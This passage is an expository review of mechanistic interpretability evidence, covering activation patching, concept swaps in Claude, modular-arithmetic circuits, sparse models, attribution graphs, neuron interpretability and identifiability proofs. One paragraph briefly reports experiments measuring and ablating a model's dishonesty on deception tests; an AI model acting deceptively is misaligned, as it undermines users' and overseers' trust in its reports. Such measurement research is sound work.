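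GPT-2 provides better evidence. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Patching the residual stream changed it about 70% of the time in their experiments. They also object that the preferred name's lead can halve while its probability barely changes, for example from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that cutting the lead by nearly half still matters, because several components often contribute to one signal and three such cuts together would change the answer.

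The two groups largely agree about what happens inside GPT-2. Both found the information about name order in the residual stream at the same layer, and hardly any in the MLP. Wu and colleagues' stricter measure would have rejected the suspicious direction, which is a good reason to use it. But the mechanism standard requires an explanation of how the network produces its usual answers. A patch that works through a normally inactive pathway does not provide one, whether or not we call it an illusion.

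### Swapping a spider for an ant

Researchers have since run much larger experiments on commercial models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the concepts that Claude has available to put into words. They calculated how a small change in an activation affects each token's score, at that point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gave them one direction per token at each layer. Pushing an activation along the "spider" direction makes Claude more likely, on average, to say "spider". The J-space is their name for the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

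In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The prompt does not contain the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" would then have 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

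On 50 prompts with an unspoken step of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the spider took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that Claude used the animal to work out the number, and that the swap did not change the answer directly, as it would have if the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

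Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the effect was specific to the J-space. They estimated the direction for each unspoken concept by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance but had more effect on the answer. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed.

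An experiment with passages in Spanish and other languages shows most clearly the advantage of changing a network over probing it. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the "Spanish" direction was active whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer about which language the passage was in. Asked for a famous author in that language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. A probe would have detected "Spanish" in every case, without showing that only some of the answers depended on it.

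In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. This lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on tests without interruptions. When they removed 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the original model did not change its score, which suggests that the training reduced dishonesty through them. On a different test of deception, removing a similar set also made the original model worse, so that result is harder to interpret.

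The J-space directions have an important limitation as evidence. Gurnee and colleagues defined them by their effect on what Claude says, so we should expect that changing them can change what it says. The experiments on unspoken steps are more informative, because the swapped word was not the answer. Even in these, a swap applied at every position in the text may create activations that Claude would never produce on its own. The directions also cover only concepts that have a single-token name, and the swaps often failed when the original concept was only weakly present.

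The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, part of a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who work on the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels anything, as Axios noted in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). The swaps are evidence about how Claude reaches its answers whether or not it feels anything.

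### Knowing that a part matters

An ablation can show that a network needs a component without showing what the component does. Similarly, removing a fuse silences a radio, though the fuse does not produce the sound. The experiment is still an advance over a forecast, which cannot show that the network needs the component, but the mechanism standard also requires an account of what each part does.

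Path patching showed Wang and colleagues that three heads raised the score of "Mary", but not whether these heads copy names. To find out, the team calculated from the weights what each head would write if it read from a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

A well-chosen set of interventions can also show what information a part passes on. The team suspected that the heads that detect repetition pass on the position of the first "John", not the name. When they replaced these heads' output with output from sentences where the position differed, the lead of "Mary" fell almost as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When only the name differed, the effect was less than 8% as large. This is good evidence because the two replacements differ in only one respect, whereas a single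 ablation would have removed both kinds of information.

Most interventions on large models don't go this far. Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that later layers use the animal to get the number of legs, but not how they do so. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what puts "spider" into the J-space. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to fill in these steps. These diagrams trace a model's answer back through the features that led to it.

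## Evidence from reconstruction: mechanisms written out step by step

The mechanism standard requires the steps that lead from input to output. Researchers have come closest to supplying them for a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting restarts from zero at 113, much as the hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too, a delayed improvement called grokking.

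### Adding by turning a circle

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). To add two numbers, the attention layer and the MLP add their angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

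The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc)

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

The method can be worked by hand with a modulus of 5, where 3 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identity for the cosine of a sum gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the identity for the sine gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. The angle with that cosine and sine is 144°, the position of 2.

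| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A second frequency helps because it gives low scores to the wrong answers that scored highest at the first. Adding frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, since at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

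Nanda and colleagues found these steps in the weights. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce the weights between the neurons and the output scores with an error below 0.55%. When the team combined the neurons' outputs according to those weights, cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) accounted for 93–98% of the variation in the results.

They then tested the formulas inside the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 roughly followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formula's values raised the loss, a measure of error, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made performance much worse, but removing everything else, which the account leaves out, cut the loss by 70%.

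The team also used the account to trace how the mechanism formed during training, which they had not relied on to construct the account. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how badly without them. The circular mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes, although performance on new sums stayed poor until about 9,400. By then the mechanism was in place, and the network was starting to discard what it had memorised. From its answers alone, the network would have seemed to learn addition quite suddenly.

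### The same answers from another algorithm

A different network can give the same answers by another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always weights the two numbers equally. Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles. The network with ordinary attention added the angles, a method the paper calls the Clock. The other used the Pizza method, which starts by finding the midpoint between the two numbers' points.

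A clock face shows why the midpoint is useful. The pairs 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 12 and 8 each add up to 8 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on the line that runs from 4 through the centre to 10. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

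The two methods give these scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Both methods give the right answer the highest score, so correct answers alone could not tell them apart. But the Pizza's extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The right answer's score followed this pattern in the network with constant attention but not in the other network.

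When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had not considered the Pizza formula might have taken the 75% as decent support for the Clock and dismissed the rest as noise.

The same network contained three more circles that made little difference to its answers. On their own, they gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues think they were useful early in training and then faded. A probe could easily have found them, but an explanation that gave them a major role would have been wrong.

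Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it abruptly between the Clock and the Pizza, and some networks learned neither. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the Clock's trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

Multiplication was harder to interpret, and researchers suspected that networks used a messier method for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order. The network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle, and the waves become clear when one arranges the numbers by exponent. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 starting from 2⁰ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. To multiply 3 by 4, one can write them as 2³ and 2² and add the exponents, which gives 2⁵. Because the powers repeat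 every four steps, this equals 2¹, or 2.

### Networks built to be readable

Language models do many things at once, and nobody knows in advance what formulas to look for. OpenAI researchers tried to make the problem easier by training language models to have simple mechanisms. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

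The circuit that closes quotation marks in Python code works in two steps. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on any opening quote, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing quote. The model could still do the task after everything outside the circuit was replaced with average values, but it did very badly when only the circuit was removed.

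Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list, which needs two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result depends on the number of tokens. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the circuit treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit treats it as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list can make the circuit treat that list as nested.

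The researchers predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then found them in the whole model. This is much better evidence than another high score on ordinary lists, because a model that counted brackets properly would score just as well on those. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, so those models may also use some kind of average, although other methods could fail on long lists too.

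These are small models trained on Python code, and the researchers interpreted three circuits that they chose because they seemed simple. Each circuit took about a day of work. The researchers could give only a rough outline of the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect to build a leading model this way.

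They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became far more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some information in a translatable form, but not that the dense model has the same simple circuit.

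Later work suggests that the readability comes from the sparse weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models.

### Tracing an answer through Claude

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a readable copy of parts of a model that people already used, so that they could explain it. Their cross-layer transcoder imitates the computation of the model's MLPs, rather than rewriting an activation as a sparse autoencoder does. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

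The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half the prompts. The test was harder than average because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, but a copy that disagrees with the original half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer.

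They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. If an MLP's real output is 10 and the features supply only 7, the software adds an error term of 3. It also fixes the attention patterns at their values in the original. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because if they had supplied 2, the software would have added 8.

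An attribution graph shows how the features in the corrected copy affect one another on that prompt. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to the "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, "Texas" adds 2 to the input of "say Austin". A full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential parts, and researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

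For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has two main branches. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. Together, the branches lead to "Austin". The team also found evidence of a shortcut alongside these two steps.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the branches by suppressing features in Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" did the reverse. They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects. The selective effects show that the two branches are at least partly separate, which adds to the evidence from swapping Texas for California.

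Claude adds 36 and 59 without the carrying step that children learn at school. One path works out the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and one set of features responds to totals around 92. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given a sum ending in 2, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report the mismatch and warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiments support the claim that Claude computes the last digit and the rough size on separate paths, but the account is not precise enough to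 predict every answer.

The researchers could also check their labels for arithmetic features, because they could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text. The full set of sums showed that it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9, and not to other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8. They expected such mistakes to be worse for features connected with refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

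### Whether the copy works like the original

Ameisen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that a mechanism in the replacement model also exists in Claude. One of their examples is a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. In a replacement model with separate features for each layer, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer replacement model compressed this into a much shorter path. If the original model does strengthen the signal gradually, the shorter diagram is easier to read because it omits steps that the model takes.

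Comparisons between the copy and the original gave mixed results. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened when researchers removed the first feature from the original, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy than single steps.

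Some of the agreement between the intervention experiments and the graph is also automatic. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Changes in Claude's output are better evidence, and the researchers treat them as such.

Holding the attention patterns fixed creates another gap. When Claude was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how Claude identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in attention. Later work by Anthropic has made progress on explaining attention. Error terms can also hide what matters. When Claude refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, nearly everything the graph showed on those letters was error.

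Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying on about a quarter of prompts, but this does not mean they understand a quarter of Claude's computation. The examples they published come from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

An attribution graph is thus a how-possibly explanation until someone tests it on the original model. Steps that pass can be attributed to that model, at the level of detail tested. Claude does seem to work out the state as a step toward naming the capital. This is a small part of its mechanism, and the finding could be true even if the 30 million features that helped researchers reach it are not the units Claude computes with.

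### Neurons or learned features

Researchers built replacement models because they thought that a network's own neurons were unreadable, which they mostly attributed to superposition, the storage of more features than the network has dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could store three features in it by placing them 120° apart. The features would then interfere with each other. If only one of them is on, at strength 1, reading either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, so a network can store many more features than dimensions there with much less interference.

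If a network uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, one neuron will respond to several unrelated features. But as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron can do that without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one as the sum of their outputs and the other as the difference. Both neurons respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons. Neurons with mixed responses are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

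In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that interpretability researchers had largely misread their own evidence. He went back to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which he had helped find the standard examples. The most famous was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

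He also retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. When he made the network smaller, its neurons represented broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of mixtures of unrelated things. If lack of space forced networks into superposition, we would expect neurons in the smaller networks to be more mixed.

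Cammarata thinks most neurons in language models that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one function and took on related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

In preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

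The contrast is striking, but the studies used different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. If a neuron that detects the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines, one person might count two jobs and another only one, detecting things from that period.

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the tested neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easy.

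A harder test was to switch a neuron off and then put back the activity its description predicted. In the range where neurons are strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result is more convincing evidence than a successful prediction of when the neuron is active, because it shows that the descriptions capture much of what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have functions unrelated to one another.

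Critics doubted how much follows from this. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because someone could know the main function of almost every neuron without knowing how billions of connections turn a question into an answer.

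*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised a more specific objection. It allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The number seems more important for explanation, since anyone tracing an answer has to follow the neurons that are left, however many others they can ignore.

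Other researchers have given Goodfire partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as when they are active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single neuron seldom explains an answer, even when it is readable.

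*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Each side may also be right about a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, researchers could read the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need learned directions to read what passes between layers.

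Neurons have one clear advantage under the mechanism standard because the network actually computes them. Learned features come from a second network, so whoever uses them has to show that they correspond to anything in the first. But a real part is not always the right unit for an explanation. The network that adds modulo 113 uses 44 neurons for frequency 14, and studying one of them alone would not reveal how the network adds. The explanation became clear when Nanda and colleagues described the wave that those neurons compute together. Goodfire's figures mostly concern what single neurons do, and nobody has yet shown in comparable detail how the neurons of a large language model combine to produce an answer.

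## Proofs and audits: can the evidence single out one mechanism?

Researchers can write out every step of a mechanism, test it successfully, and still be wrong if a different mechanism would have passed the same tests. This is a problem of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the evidence and the stated assumptions single out one explanation. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we cannot work out either of them, and measuring the sum more precisely will not help. If we also learn that one is 4 larger than the other, they must be 7 and 3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates this problem from estimation error, which researchers can reduce by collecting more data.

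### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that knowing every weight of a network does not give us a simpler algorithm that is true of it. Their theory defines when an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, meaning a correct higher-level description of it.

The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for it computes P = A OR B and Q = NOT (A AND B), then returns P AND Q. To claim that a network runs this algorithm, researchers assign one group of neurons to P and another to Q, with a rule that translates each group's activations into 0 or 1. The groups cannot overlap, and some neurons may belong to neither.

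The claim can then be tested by intervening on both the algorithm and the network. On the input (0, 0), P is 0, Q is 1 and the algorithm returns 0. If we set P to 1, the value it has on the input (1, 0), the algorithm returns 1. So researchers run the network on (0, 0), patch in the activations that P's neurons have on (1, 0), and check whether the network now outputs 1 too. The share of such tests that the network passes is its interchange intervention accuracy. For a perfect match, this must hold for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

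τ(network under i) = algorithm under ω(i)

Here τ translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually have to re-express the activations before dividing them into groups. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that stores two inputs as coordinates rotated by 20°. It represents (1, 0) as roughly (0.94, −0.34) and (0, 1) as (0.34, 0.94), so both inputs affect both numbers. Rotating the numbers back separates the inputs. This rotation is a simple alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated the map can be.

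### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
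4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost always holds for transformers before training, if we ignore the limited precision of computers. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues think it usually holds in practice.

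The proof constructs a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Because no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can assign the values the variables should have for that input. When researchers replace the value of one of these variables, they may create a combination that no ordinary input produces, and the map has to turn it back into an activation so that the network can continue. By the third assumption, some activation leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map can send the combination there. The network then passes the test only because the algorithm's answers were built into the map.

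The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. One experiment used the task of picking the indirect object, which earlier researchers had traced in GPT-2. The algorithm in this experiment has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times ("A and B … A gave to B") or in reverse the second time ("A and B … B gave to A").

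They tried to match this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task. The most complex maps matched the algorithm to every model, with 100% accuracy even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. For the largest model, a complex map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training. A linear map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, came close to those results only once the model had finished training.

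Other results were less extreme. On a simpler task with a small network, complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy before the network was trained. But one algorithm, which began by copying the first part of the input, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most complex map was too small. The maps for the names task also failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the answers, as powerful probes can.

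### An XOR network with 45,702 explanations

Many explanations can pass the usual tests even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first searched for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, so that the gates' values agreed with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found that both fitted the network. There were 159 ways to place them in it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

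In a second XOR network, one neuron can have two interpretations. The neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1. Researchers have to choose the activation level that separates a gate's 0 from its 1, and the interpretation depends on that choice.

| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron's activation | Gate's value if the line is at 0.321 | Gate's value if the line is at −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
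| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretation | | NOT (A OR B) | NOT (A AND B) |

The neuron next to it has the same pattern. One circuit containing both neurons had 24 valid interpretations. In half of them, the first neuron computed NOT (A AND B) and the second computed NOT (A OR B), and in the other half the two functions were swapped.

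Part of this ambiguity comes from describing neurons as logic gates. The statement "This neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1" is true and favours neither interpretation. Some of the other differences are also smaller than the counts suggest. When Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this network, but two of these use the same neurons in the same way and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 0 or 1. Circuits that merely add idle parts to a smaller circuit can also pass the test for circuits.

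Even so, the numbers are too large to dismiss as differences in wording. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

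### Redundancy in language models

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but it is possible to check every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) did this for groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets. It used questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step made three small models rank the intermediate answer ("France") above the final one ("Paris") in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

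In 17 of those 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, and either alone was enough to change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model had been unsure (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

If both subsets are normally active, this redundancy is a property of the network rather than a gap in the evidence, and a full explanation should include both subsets.

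Circuits can also differ just because the search for them is noisy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, some with common tokens and others with rare ones. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. They also trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

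Other studies have found differences between circuits that matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one version of a task can work poorly on another version, which suggests that a single task can involve several mechanisms. Researchers therefore can't tell from a diagram whether two circuits are really different and have to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

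### Assumptions that papers leave out

If the evidence fits several explanations, a paper that favours one needs assumptions to rule out the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state these assumptions. A patching study, for example, may assume that its circuit includes every route by which the network produces the behaviour, that patching does not activate a dormant route, and that the chosen score measures the behaviour.

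They first audited ten papers, chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required.

Lin and Liu then had two coders classify 30 papers, and again found no such section. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, between 19 and 26 papers used a good score in place of stated assumptions.

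The first audit also has weaknesses. Only one person classified the ten papers, and at least one classification seems too harsh. The audit lists the GPT-2 study by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could have refuted its claims, but the team tested its circuit for completeness and reported failures.

The audit is therefore poor evidence about how common the problem is, but its recommendation is sensible. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. This would have helped in a case they cite, where researchers treated the features found by sparse autoencoders as a network's basic units. Patrick Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is hard to explain if both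 had found the same basic units.

### Ways to narrow the field

Researchers can avoid Sutter and colleagues' theorem by allowing only simple maps. A linear map can't match a network's states to an algorithm's in arbitrary ways, but using one assumes that the network stores information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored in any other way, though small recurrent networks have non-linear representations.

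Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports one that made it seem that a subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a map can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. More restrictive maps reduce this risk but can miss what a network represents. Even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

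Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues doubt this is enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and having one fewer neuron seems a weak reason to prefer an explanation. Choosing by simplicity could also favour the wrong explanation. In GPT-2, the smaller circuit for choosing a name was more faithful but less complete. Choosing the simplest explanation makes sense only if there is reason to think training produces simple mechanisms.

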